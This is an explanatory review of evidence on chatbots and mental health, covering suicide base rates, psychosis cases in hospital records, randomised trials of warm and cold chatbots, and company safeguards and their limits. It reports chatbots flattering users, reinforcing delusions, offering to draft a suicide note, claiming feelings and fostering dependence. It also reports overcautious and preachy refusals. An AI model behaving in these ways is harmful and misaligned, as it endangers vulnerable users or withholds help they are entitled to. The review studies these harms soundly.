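Even a perfect count would measure only the distress that users express to ChatGPT, whatever caused it. A man who loses his job and tells ChatGPT that he plans to die would be counted in the 0.15% whether the reply helps him, harms him or makes no difference. The count would miss anyone who hides such a plan. The attachment figure comes closer to measuring a harm, because the attachment is to the chatbot itself, but some of these users may already have had nobody else to talk to.

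In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Psychiatrists writing that month still used the 2025 estimate for psychosis and mania for comparison.

### Cases in hospital records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-related psychosis among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI, kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read what staff had written about them. That left 73 patients. Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use,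 and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

The first 28 make up 0.013% of everyone in the records. In the Danish records described earlier, the equivalent figure is 11 of 53,974 patients, or 0.02%. Both are probably undercounts.

Bergson and colleagues' estimate measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07%, although they write that it "converges" with that figure. Theirs is the share of one hospital's psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose psychosis seemed to get worse with chatbot use. OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, for any reason, so even an exact match between the two would have been a coincidence.

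### How many deaths to expect anyway

For suicide, it is possible to estimate roughly how many users would die if chatbots had no effect at all. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. Applied to ChatGPT's weekly users, that gives:

1.2 billion × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

This is about 2,100 a week, or 300 a day. The figure is rough because suicide rates differ several-fold between countries and age groups, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. If their rate were 8 or 10 per 100,000 instead of 9, the annual total would be 12,000 lower or higher.

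The deaths in lawsuits and news reports are a tiny fraction of 108,000, so their number cannot show whether ChatGPT makes its users more or less likely to die by suicide. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, about 1,100 more people would die each year, but nobody could detect the increase in a total that is uncertain by many thousands. A 1% decrease would be equally hard to detect. ChatGPT might also prevent some suicides and contribute to others. If a chatbot talked 3,000 people out of suicide and drew 2,000 others into it, the total would fall even though the chatbot had contributed to 2,000 deaths.

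A death in the same week as ChatGPT use can be a coincidence, but the base rate doesn't explain what the chatbot wrote. According to the Raine family's complaint, ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note. Judging whether such a reply changed the outcome requires evidence about that person from the transcript, their medical history and the people who knew them.

OpenAI's 0.15% is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Each week, more than 800 users show explicit signs of suicidal planning for every suicide expected from the base rate. Even if everyone who died had shown such signs, more than 99.8% of the users who showed them would survive the week.

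### Randomised trials

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the first large trial of how regular chatbot use affects people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The table gives the regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's starting score. Negative coefficients mean a better outcome.

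| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| Longer daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

All of these are small. The last row received most of the attention, because people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also wasn't designed to test the effect of usage time. The pre-registered questions in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern voice and topic.

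The random comparisons have a subtler weakness. Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, which the assigned version affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text 4.4. Six minutes is about average for the first group but above average for the second, so comparing people who spent equal time means comparing somewhat different kinds of people. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for this.

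A larger British trial tested a warmer personality. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 adults to talk to a version of Llama, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To control how hard the model tried to befriend people, they added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state as it wrote:

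h′ = h + λv

h is the model's internal state, v is the direction for seeking a relationship, and λ is the dose. The chatbot was cold and formal at λ = −1, while at λ = +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and described experiences it could not have had. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

After a month, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation over that period. People who talked about emotional matters ended up slightly worse off than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse off than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once. Kirk and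 colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm.

People with a warm chatbot did become more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. But the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers compare to the early stages of dependence. They estimate that a warm chatbot produces one additional case for every 23 people. The effects peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3.

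A month with a warm chatbot raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still did not believe it, and a small shift in opinion is not a delusion. But the result is directly relevant to AI-associated delusions because this belief is the most common theme in the 185 reports from harmed users, and participants were randomly assigned, so the chatbot's manner caused the shift in ordinary people.

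Neither trial included a group that didn't use a chatbot, but Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did. They had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

These null results are reassuring about typical adults who use chatbots for a few minutes a day. They provide little evidence about people like Allan Brooks, who spent nearly 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, and none about suicide. At the worldwide suicide rate, we would expect only one suicide among the participants of about 70 trials the size of Kirk's.

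### Heavy use and low mood

Surveys reach heavier users but lack random assignment. The large American survey mentioned earlier is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). Among people who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and similar differences, the estimated odds were 29% higher for daily users (95% interval 15% to 46%). Depression was linked with personal use but not with use for work or school.

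If AI use caused the depression, the heaviest users should have had the worst symptoms, but they did not. On a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The survey asked about "artificial intelligence" in general, not about chatbots. Perlis and colleagues do not conclude whether AI use leads to depression or depression leads people to use AI.

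There is decent evidence that low mood leads people to use chatbots. In another American survey, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. If people turn to chatbots because they feel bad, chatbot use and depression would be linked even if chatbots were harmless.

*Beyond Frequency* found that how often Chinese university students used AI was not associated with depression. Students who used AI for company had slightly more symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but so did students who used it for writing (0.060) or programming (0.057). It seems unlikely that programming with a chatbot is more depressing than relying on one for friendship. Deadlines more plausibly explain the programming result, and something similar may explain the other two.

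Following the same people over time helps to establish whether heavy chatbot use comes before lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. After adjusting for earlier well-being and current use, it found that more intensive use at the start did not significantly predict lower well-being at the end. It did find an indirect link, because intensive users tended to remain so, and those using the app intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and felt worse.

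The size of that link is the product of its two steps. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 more well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

An effect of a fiftieth of a standard deviation would be too small for anyone to notice in themselves, although a few people could be badly affected even when the average effect is small. The study lasted a year, but it does not clearly establish the order of events, because the researchers measured current use, time with others and final well-being in the same survey. A person who became depressed that spring might have stopped seeing friends and used the app instead. The 63% of participants who dropped out had also used the app more intensively than those who came back, so the final data lack many of the users most relevant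 to the question of harm.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another trial, daily texting with a chatbot helped less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. College students who had a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without one.

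The strongest result for a clinical problem comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues, who reported the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, measured on the same 27-point scale that Perlis and colleagues used. This 3.5-point gap is several times the difference between daily AI users and non-users in their survey, and random assignment supports the conclusion that Therabot caused the improvement.

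A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since people on it know they are getting no treatment yet. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or how much of the benefit came from receiving any attention at all. The results also don't carry over to ChatGPT or Character.AI, whose users don't get the specialized design or supervision that participants had. Therabot's developers trained it on therapy conversations written for the purpose, and judged it by whether symptoms improved, not by whether users came back. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in if a participant seemed to be at risk.

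Older therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa guide users through set exercises. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes possible benefits for depression and anxiety but calls the evidence preliminary and mixed. People who cannot get an appointment often have no realistic alternative to a chatbot. A chatbot that refused every conversation about distress would prevent some harm but also take away some relief, and nobody yet knows which would be greater.

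### Cause, trigger or consequence

There are three possible explanations for the severe cases. A chatbot might make a healthy person ill. It might set off or worsen an illness in someone already vulnerable. Or the illness might come first and lead the person to spend whole nights talking to a chatbot, in which case the conversations are a symptom.

| Explanation | Who becomes ill | What comes first | What happens if the chatbot becomes safer |
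|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the illness | Includes people with no known risk | Heavy use | Fewer people become ill |
| The chatbot triggers or worsens it | Mostly people with earlier illness, family history, drug use or lost sleep | Vulnerability, then heavy use | Fewer, later or milder episodes |
| The illness causes the heavy use | The same people as without chatbots | Early symptoms | As many episodes, with different themes |

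Using hospital records from Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a much larger share than among patients whose chatbot use was neutral. The findings are compatible because 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, so most of the first-episode patients had been unwell in some other way before.

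People in a first episode of psychosis may be easier to influence because they have not yet learned to distrust their own certainty. But early psychosis also often brings sleepless nights and a sudden interest in hidden meanings, and either could lead someone to a chatbot before anyone notices they are ill. The raters worked from clinicians' notes and mostly could not tell whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. They agreed on the category in 83% of cases, using a scheme that nobody has validated clinically.

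Dohnány and colleagues favour the trigger explanation in *Technological folie à deux*, arguing that people whose illness already affects how they update beliefs or test them against reality may face a greater risk from a chatbot that agrees with them. A trigger is a kind of cause, although some people defend chatbots on the grounds that the user was already ill. If a man with a family history of bipolar disorder has an episode that he would not have had that year without the chatbot, the chatbot contributed to it.

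Different explanations can also be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. For example, the chatbot Noah probably did not start the 19-year-old's illness but may well have prolonged it.

Dated chat logs linked to medical records would be the best evidence for telling these possibilities apart. Researchers could check whether signs of illness, such as messages at all hours or disorganised writing, appeared before or after the chatbot's replies became extreme, and compare the logs with those of similar users who stayed well.

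Changes to the products can also help show whether chatbots cause harm. Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for users under 18 allows a comparison between users just under 18 and those just over it, who differ little except in age. If chatbots were causing harm, the younger group's mental health should have improved relative to the older group's. If heavy use were only a symptom of poor mental health, the ban should have made little difference. Companies already test new versions on randomly chosen users, as Chai did with its engagement training. They could go further by recording signs of distress in those tests as well as the number of messages.

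For suicide, the numbers needed are far beyond any university. A standard formula gives the total number of deaths that a trial with two equal groups must observe to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

Here R is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. If a chatbot doubled the risk, researchers would need to observe about 65 deaths, which at the worldwide rate means following about 240,000 people in each group for a year. To detect a 10% increase, they would need about 3,500 deaths, which means following 18 million people in each group for a year. Companies with hundreds of millions of users do release new versions to groups of that size. But to learn whether one version was more dangerous than another, they would have to link their records to death registers, which would raise problems of privacy and consent.

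## Safeguards that companies have added, and how well they work

Companies have changed their chatbots without waiting for large trials. They have added tests before release, retrained their models, added software around them and restricted some accounts. OpenAI and Character.AI, which both faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, have done several of these things.

### Tests before release

Before launching a model, a company can send it a set of difficult messages and score the replies. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and promised afterwards to add one. In October 2025 it also added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard set for its future models, and it ran both on GPT-5.1. Willison complained that OpenAI published the scores with "vanishingly little detail"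 about what the tests contain. Outsiders can therefore see that a score rose, but they need independent testing to find out whether replies improved in the conversations that worry clinicians.

In a staged rollout, the company gives a new version to a small group first. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but only if the company is looking for that fault. Microsoft's limited preview exposed Bing Chat's hostile replies early, but OpenAI did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy in its small user trial in April 2025.

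### Retraining with clinicians

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated the replies of different models. In an example OpenAI published, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The updated model replies that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the fear, suggests a breathing exercise and a crisis line, and asks a question that keeps the conversation going.

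OpenAI measured the update's effect in three ways and estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Compliant replies in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
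| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI's headline claim of a 65% fall in bad replies comes from comparing the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5 in live traffic. It did not publish the starting rate, so the share of bad replies could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also wrote the standard and estimated its own compliance with it.

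The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, and found a smaller improvement. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

The automated scores appear to show the largest gains but are the least informative. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies, and the company had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new version would probably score better on them even if it were no better overall. Tests that OpenAI already had in August showed smaller gains. On requests for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, so about one hard prompt in nine still got a reply that broke the rules.

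### What independent tests found

Outsiders cannot repeat the live-traffic estimate because they do not have the conversations. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study by Shen and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*, cannot be used to check it, because the tests were run on 28 and 29 August 2025, before the update. The researchers sent 79 psychotic messages and 79 ordinary ones to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times (2026) that they found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 did do better than the free version, which most people were using. The baseline for OpenAI's claim was therefore a model that was hardly better than its predecessor at this task.

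About a month after OpenAI's announcement, psychologists in Britain reported that ChatGPT-5 still reinforced delusions and risky behaviour in simulated crises, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025).

Later models did better in some tests. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 produced much less delusional content than GPT-4o. But the older GPT-4 Turbo, which produced such content in 32.3% of replies, also did better than GPT-4o, so part of the improvement only reversed an earlier decline.

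Other results, however, suggest that a company's newest model is not necessarily its safest. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of test messages about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. The three models ranked in the same order for eating disorders and substance abuse. The study compares them with Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot that did far better, so its results call for the same caution as OpenAI's.

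*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations from four countries. When the conversations were judged without the user's history, the share of health conversations rated high-risk rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This is weak evidence against the October update, because people may have brought harder questions to the newer models and most health questions have nothing to do with suicide or delusions. It does suggest that OpenAI's tests leave out much of what people ask.

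### Limits on romance and claims of feeling

Some companies also train or instruct their models not to act like a lover or a conscious being. Character.AI limited the romantic replies its chatbots could give teenagers before it ended open-ended chats for them, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. By August 2026, OpenAI's rules for users under 18 barred ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings or consciousness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

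In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot increased attachment and belief in AI consciousness, which supports banning chatbots from claiming to have feelings. But the participants were adults, and the warm version differed from the cold one in several ways, so the trial does not show how much such a ban would achieve on its own.

Some models follow such limits better than others. In *DelusionEval*, 53.4% of Grok 4.20's replies built up a personal relationship with the user, compared with 36.0% for GPT-4o and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. Every 100 extra messages of history raised GPT-5.4's figure by about 6 percentage points, so the limit weakens in the long conversations where attachment forms.

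*CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, includes a prompt from a teenager who finds AI easier to talk to than classmates and asks the model to become a lasting character called Nyx. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed, and it failed 31.9% of the benchmark's prompts overall. GPT-5.4 had the worst failure rate, 58%, although it did comparatively well with delusions. The newer GPT-5.5 failed 21.7%, and Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3%.

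### Rerouting, crisis lines and reminders

Software around the model can act when the model's training fails. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a router that can pass a sensitive conversation to a different model. A user who had chosen GPT-4o might write about despair and get the next reply from GPT-5. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models "mid-chat" (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

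Rerouting a conversation to a second model should help if that model is safer and the classifier detects the danger. OpenAI has not separated the effect of rerouting from that of retraining. The 65% fall in bad replies about suicide covers the new model and the additional safeguards together.

ChatGPT and Character.AI also show links to crisis lines when a user mentions suicide. The links are easy to add, and some people may call who otherwise would not have. The companies can count how often they display the links, but they can't tell from that count whether anyone got help.

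ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, and Character.AI shows all its users a reminder after an hour. These reminders are much milder than Microsoft's turn caps on Bing Chat, which forced users to start a new conversation. A user who dismisses a reminder continues with the same context, including any earlier replies that agreed with a delusion. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend break prompts and "sleep nudges" for heavy users, but write that researchers still need to test prevention strategies.

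### Age prediction and parental controls

ChatGPT began estimating users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that the model bases its estimate on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes. If the account seems to belong to someone under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play and depictions of self-harm. Adults restricted by mistake can lift the restrictions by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

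OpenAI published no error rate, but errors could affect many people on a large service. About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If an age model caught 90% of those minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would miss 200,000 minors and restrict 900,000 adults, who would have to prove their age or accept a children's version. A stricter threshold would catch more minors but also flag more adults.

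Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users it believes to be 13 to 17 in a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders. The alerts reach only families who have linked their accounts, and OpenAI did not say how many have or what happened after the alerts it sent. Chakarian reported in 2026 that ChatGPT's safeguards against teenage suicide had failed to alert parents.

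### Trusted contacts for adults

In May 2026, OpenAI launched a feature that lets adults nominate one other adult to receive a similar alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The chosen person has a week to accept the invitation. If a classifier later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims for them to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that mentions self-harm but includes none of the chat.

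ChatGPT's optional trusted contact feature can alert another person, which OpenAI's safeguards for suicidal adults did not do in 2025. It covers personal accounts in most countries, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. It works only if the user has someone to name and names them before the crisis. People who have withdrawn from everybody, as many did in the cases described earlier, are the least likely to do that. OpenAI cites evidence that social connection protects against suicide. This is a good reason to try the feature, but it does not show whether the alerts save anyone.

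### Character.AI's rule for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI went further, announcing that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. To identify users under 18, the company combined its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the rule as in force from 25 November.

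The company wrote that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In doing so, it accepted that filtering out content about sex and self-harm might not be enough.

Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but some observers doubted that the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). A teenager who passes as an adult keeps full access, and one who is blocked can look for another app. The limit ends exposure for teenagers who then stay away from chatbots, but Character.AI gave no data when it announced the rule on whether these teenagers sleep more, see more of their friends or feel less depressed.

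### Privacy and unhelpful refusals

To alert a parent or friend, a company has to scan private messages and let employees read some of them. OpenAI limits what it shares with the parent or friend, and adults have to opt in to Trusted Contact. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to report threats to other people to the police, but not self-harm.

Better detection would probably require more surveillance. In the high-risk cases examined in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the user had usually already disclosed the fact that made the reply dangerous, such as an ulcer or suicidal thoughts, in the same chat or an earlier one. A system that checked this history could avoid some harmful replies, but it would have to store and read sensitive medical information, from which others could infer more about the user.

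Alerts may also discourage disclosure. Some teenagers might stop writing about suicide once they know that a parent could hear of it, so the chatbot would have nothing to detect and the parent would get no alert. For others, who confide only in a chatbot, an alert might be the only way an adult finds out. Learning which group is larger would require studying what teenagers do after their parents turn the alerts on.

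Stricter models can also fail people by being too cautious. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT and promised to address them. The October update was meant to avoid the abrupt refusals described earlier by having the chatbot continue the conversation while withholding dangerous details.

Continuing the conversation can also be risky. *CAREBench* includes a user who writes at three in the morning about suicidal thoughts and calls the model their only support. Claude Fable 5 recognised the crisis but then gave a long coping guide. The benchmark counts this as a weakness because it lets the chatbot stand in for a therapist. A clinician worried about abandoning the user might prefer that reply to a short referral.

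### Replika in 2023

A safeguard can also hurt users by changing a companion they are attached to. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject".

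Some users described heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention lines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose from 4 of 3,072 before the update (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 after it (0.65%). The negative mood lasted for most of the month, and there was no similar shift in the same period of 2022. This is good evidence that the update upset people who post on these forums. However, a count of phrases cannot show how many users became ill, and those who did not mind the update had less reason to post.

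To test whether changes to a companion cause mourning, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated their expected mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale if the companion turned cold, compared with 8 if nothing changed. An option to restore the old companion lowered the rating from 51 to 39. In another experiment, an upgrade that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once also caused mourning, although participants agreed that it made the app more capable. People may misjudge how they would react to a real update, but the restore option is one of the few remedies in this field that anyone has tested on users in a randomized experiment.

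### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from its launch on 13 May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it. At the GPT-5 launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one user who wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, but from September ChatGPT could automatically switch emotional conversations to a different model.

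On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth people had asked for. It did not give safety as the reason. The percentage was small partly because most users had no access to GPT-4o by then. With several hundred million users, 0.1% is several hundred thousand people.

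The #keep4o protesters called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of 10 February. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but four days later the company removed the interface version that matched the one in ChatGPT.

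Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Users wrote about losing access, but also about changes in the model's behaviour and how OpenAI handled them. Many had built habits of work or companionship around GPT-4o that did not transfer to its successor. The posts come from people who joined a campaign, so they cannot show how most former users felt.

Some evidence supported withdrawing GPT-4o on safety grounds, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. In *SimAI* (2026), which ran long conversations with 42 simulated vulnerable users, GPT-4o was the riskiest of three models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a small newer model, in 14 scripted emotional conversations. When a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below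 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that should come from a professional, especially about panic attacks.

Keeman and Keeman also found almost identical scores for empathy, and concluded that users had mistaken a change in caution for a loss of warmth. That conclusion is doubtful because an automated judge gave the scores, and such a judge agreed poorly with people about empathy in the study by Aquilina and colleagues. OpenAI itself had acknowledged that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

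When a company withdraws a model, longer notice or a period when both the old and new models are available would make the change easier for users, but it would also keep them on the riskier model for longer. Moving a user's data to the new model is not enough, because people may decide that a companion is no longer the same one even if the service and their data survive, according to earlier research reviewed in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026).

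### Which measures have outcome evidence

| Measure | Evidence about the chatbot's replies | Evidence about what happens to users |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with clinicians | OpenAI's tests, and mixed results from outsiders | None |
| Limits on romance and claimed feelings | Independent tests, with large differences between models | A randomised trial in adults: less attachment and less belief in AI consciousness with a colder chatbot |
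| Rerouting, crisis lines and break reminders | OpenAI's estimate for suicide, which combines several measures | None |
| Age prediction, parental alerts and trusted contacts | No published error rates | None |
| Character.AI's rule for minors | Removes the chats if the age check works | None |
| Option to restore a changed companion | Not applicable | An experiment with an imagined update: less mourning |

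None of this evidence concerns suicide or psychosis, though hospital records might eventually help. Bergson and colleagues searched notes up to April 2026, six months after OpenAI's update. They found 28 cases of chatbot-related psychosis, 24 of which date from after GPT-4o's release. With so few patients, even a halving of new cases after October 2025 would be hard to tell from chance. Some American states now require certain safeguards by law, although no one has yet measured whether those safeguards prevent harm.

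## Reporting harms: incident databases, company disclosure and legal duties

Judging whether safeguards prevent harm requires a dependable record of the harm, and no such record exists for chatbots. The facts of a single case are usually split among several parties. The company has the messages but may never learn what happened to the user. Relatives know that the user died or lost a job, but often cannot read the conversations. A hospital has the diagnosis, but its staff may not have asked about chatbots. Journalists and lawyers assemble the facts in some cases, mostly when a family comes to them. Even a full list of those cases would not show the rate of harm, because it would leave out everyone who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

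### What press-based databases record

Two public collections are meant to fill the gap using news coverage. People can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group those about the same event under one numbered incident. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models classify each group as describing actual harm, possible harm or neither, and another model writes a summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify the information.

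Both collections include Pierre, the Belgian man who died after six weeks of conversation with Eliza. The AI Incident Database lists his death as incident 505, with seven press reports. Two come from *La Libre*, and four of the other five credit it near the top. Most of their content therefore comes from one interview with his widow and one newspaper's reading of the logs. *De Standaard* and Vice tested the app but added no new evidence about Pierre.

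The entry also contains mistakes. The first headline it lists is The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), although the article itself correctly identifies the model as GPT-J. The database dates the incident to 27 March 2023, but Pierre must have died earlier, because The Brussels Times reported that his family had met a member of the Belgian government the week before. In the database's one-sentence description, Eliza encourages him to die for the good of the planet, but according to his widow, he proposed that sacrifice himself and the chatbot did not dissuade him.

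The OECD's entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* contradicts itself. The summary names GPT-J, but the explanation below it calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based". The explanation also says the death resulted "directly" from the conversations, then says in the next sentence that they led to it "indirectly". A language model generated both words, so neither is evidence about what caused the death.

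Repeated entries are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count cases. The monitor lists Sewell Setzer's death at least twice, and apparently three times:

- OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), from November, gives his name.
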